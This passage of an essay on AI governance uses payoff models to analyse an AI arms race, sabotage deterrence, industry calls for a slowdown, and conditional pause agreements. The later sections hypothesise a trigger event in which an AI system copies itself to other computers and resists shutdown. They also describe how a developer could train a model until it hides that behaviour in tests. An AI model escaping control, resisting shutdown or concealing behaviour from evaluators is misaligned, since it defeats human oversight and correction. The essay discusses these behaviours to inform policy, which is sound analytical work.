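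So A still needs to know a good deal about B. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this requirement their main objection to MAIM. They argue that a government will expect sabotage only if it thinks its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination, so "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." A government that is not worried itself and thinks its rival's alarm is a bluff would keep building until it was attacked.

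Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also have practical doubts. If cyberdefences improve enough, missiles might be the only threat left. One side might also fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the other was training its most advanced system there. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres, so deterrence can probably only delay the most advanced systems. They still think deterrence deserves study, since a race could also lead to war.

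B's threat to sabotage A is believable if B expects to lose less by attacking than by joining the race. Joining would give B an expected loss of 2.70. Staying out and attempting sabotage, with an 80% chance of success, would give it an expected loss of 0.68, plus any loss from the attack itself. B therefore prefers sabotage as long as the attack adds less than 2.02. If that added loss comes mainly from the risk of a war as bad as an AI disaster, which is a loss of 9, B would attack if it put the chance of war below about 22%. If B put the danger from AI at 60% instead of 30%, it would accept a 47% chance of war, so greater alarm makes the threat more credible but also makes war more likely.

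Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a state might also sabotage a rival because it feared the advantage the rival would gain from AI. This motive could apply between rivals who both thought control was easy, but only if one of them was losing. A side that put the odds of losing control at 2% and had an even chance of winning would do better to race than to attack, even if the attack itself had no downside. Barnett and Scher add that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. The ability to strike back after an attack steadied nuclear rivals, but sabotage would have to come before the harm, based on what spies had found.

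Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway.

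Ignorance could be protecting both sides. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to bomb a data centre. A demonstration that convinced it otherwise might lead it to pause or to attack.

The leader could lower the risk of attack by promising not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable even if AI gave the country overwhelming power. This would be hard if its rivals were confident that it would gain that power and use it against them. If they were unsure, a modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. Uncertainty about the other side usually makes a pause harder to keep, but here it could help prevent an attack.

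### Is racing a mistake even for a side that feels safe?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that no state should want to race, whatever its rivals believe about the odds of losing control. It starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing also make, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. If so, the paper argues, a rival would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would also be terrible. Even if control held, a handful of people would have power over everybody else, including their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American democracy.

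Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which must be a slip, because holding back would then be best whatever the rival did.) With the corrected payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that the other will too.

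But if one side thinks control is easy, it no longer weighs the danger of losing control, only the dangers of war and tyranny.

The danger of war could be enough on its own to sustain a pause. If A puts the chance of losing control at 2%, it gains 0.80 by racing alone. If racing also risked a war in which A would lose 9, A would rather keep the pause once the chance of war was above about 8%. B, which puts the chance of losing control at 30%, would attack if it thought the chance of war was below 22%. So if both expect an attack to lead to war between 8% and 22% of the time, B is willing to attack and A, if it knows this, holds back. They don't have to agree about AI, only about how an attack might end, and nuclear powers have had decades to form similar views on that.

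The argument would not work if A doubted that B was worried enough to attack. It also depends on B finding out about A's project. Katzke and Futerman think a project this size would be almost impossible to hide, because it would need so much power and so many chips and people. They add that secrecy would not make it safe. If the rival's spies can get in, the rival can steal the research and keep up, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.

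The danger of tyranny is less likely to stop anyone. It is a good reason for American citizens to oppose a race, but the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain the power. The danger also gives China's leaders little reason to hold back, because their party already allows no rivals.

A state's decision depends heavily on what it expects from its rival, as another of the paper's examples shows. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about the country's survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If it thought the chance of losing control was 2%, it would hold back only if it was more than 98% sure that China would not build the system. A government that sees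 little danger can therefore agree with everything else in the paper and still race, unless it is almost certain that its rival won't build the system or is afraid of a war.

### Asking everyone to slow down

Employees and heads of AI companies have tried to get around the problem by publicly calling for a coordinated slowdown. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers of the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools for slowing AI in case a slowdown became necessary. The signers included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

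People with very different estimates of the danger can sign a request like this, which made it easy to gather signatures. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might want a brake for the same reason that people install smoke alarms. Sam Altman of OpenAI went slightly further after the Hugging Face incident, telling a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

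In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps that require different amounts of trust. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Anthropic has already committed to this step, which it can take whatever it believes about anyone else. Next, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would have to trust each other and get the government's help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

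Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The first two steps could provide some of that time without Beijing's agreement, for as long as the American lead lasts, though the extra time would help less if systems slightly behind the best are dangerous too.

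Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that same evening. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. Neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

The critics mostly talk about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump's view that what matters is who wins. In August, during an earlier argument about whether to create an AI regulator, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that new rules would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh mention a different complaint, that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the companies already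 in front.

Sacks's objection would be just as strong if AI were extremely dangerous. In the four-payoff game, a side that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too, however great the danger. Evidence about how AI systems behave therefore can't rebut his objection, though evidence about how China behaves might. An American slowdown can't supply that evidence if it is too small for Beijing to see a need to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that races because it expects others to race can bring about the race it fears.

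### Agreeing on what would change their minds

Two sides that disagree about the danger also disagree about what will happen, and they can use this to reach a deal. They could both keep building for now and sign an agreement to stop if a particular event occurs. The worried side values this agreement highly because it expects the event, while the doubter gives up little because it doesn't.

Suppose the event, or trigger, is that outside investigators confirm that an AI system has copied itself to other computers and resisted its developer's attempts to shut it down. Suppose the chance of seeing this in time is 60% if the technology would escape control and 3% if it is safe. A, which puts the chance of losing control at 2%, then expects the trigger to occur with a probability of about 4%. B, which puts the chance of losing control at 30%, expects it with a probability of about 20%. To make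 the deal as hard as possible for A, suppose also that A is ahead and certain to win the race.

| | Value to A (2%) | Value to B (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the end | 0.80 | −3.40 |
| Pause now | 0 | 0 |
| Race, but stop if the trigger occurs | 0.88 | −1.76 |

An immediate pause would make A worse off by 0.80, while the agreement leaves it slightly better off than an unrestricted race. A would lose the prize if there were a false alarm, but it puts the chance of one at only 2.9%. In return, it avoids three fifths of the small danger it does recognize. B gains 1.64 from the agreement, almost half of what it would gain from an immediate pause.

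A, the doubter, gains by signing whenever the trigger event would raise its own estimate of the danger above the 10% threshold. This trigger would raise it to 29%. Suppose the trigger were instead any escape from a closed test, which has a 90% chance of happening if the technology is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is safe. A's estimate would then rise only to 4.4% and the agreement would be worth 0.57 to A, so it would refuse. B could offer to pay A to accept a more sensitive trigger, as it could for a pause.

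Even if A would want to stop anyway once the event had occurred, an agreement would still help, because at 29% A would need to be 27% sure that B would stop too. With an agreement, both sides know in advance what the event is supposed to mean and what each has promised to do about it, rather than having to guess what the other made of the news.

The offer also tests what a doubter really thinks. A government that says AI will never resist its makers should be glad to promise to stop if AI ever does. If it refuses, it may be less sure than it sounds, or it may not see resistance as a reason to stop. But it may also distrust whoever would judge whether AI had resisted.

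That distrust could easily prevent a deal. A would sign as long as the chance of a false trigger was below about 11%. The chance is 3% in the example, so an additional 8% chance that the judges would rule against it unfairly is enough to make A refuse. B has a motive to press for such a ruling because it is losing the race, while A has a motive to insist that a real event was a software fault. Even METR and Anthropic, which were on good terms, have interpreted the same evidence differently when judging whether models were near Anthropic's warning threshold. The two governments could require a panel with members from both sides and a third country, and they could report events through the incident channel from September's summit. Neither measure would help if the panel split by nationality, as the seismologists did in 1959.

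The trigger also has to come in time. If only 10% of dangerous systems would show this warning sign before it was too late, A would lose slightly by signing and B's gain would fall from 1.64 to 0.29. A developer can make this worse without breaking any rule if it stops looking for the behaviour or trains its models until they no longer show it in tests. An agreement would have to set how often each side must look, and treat a missing report as seriously as a bad one.

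Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in such agreements. They note that armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that supporters of a moratorium would use as the signal to stop, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The objection about armies is strong against a trigger based on what a system can do, but weaker against one based on disobedience, because armies don't want weapons that ignore orders. The objection about secrecy applies to both triggers.

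The agreement would be hardest to keep after the trigger. By then A might be close to winning, and it might have learned from the escaped system how powerful that system's successors would be. If A therefore valued the prize at more than about 3.7 instead of 1, its danger threshold would rise above 29% and it would want to break the agreement. A could ask to renegotiate, and B, which would now put the danger at 90%, might accept almost any terms. A might even have signed expecting to get them. Deposits held by a third party could make this less tempting, if they were large enough and both sides had paid them while the event still seemed remote. Making the first stop short and automatic might also help. A would lose much less by pausing for a few weeks than by giving up the race, and investigators could use the time to find out whether the alarm was real.
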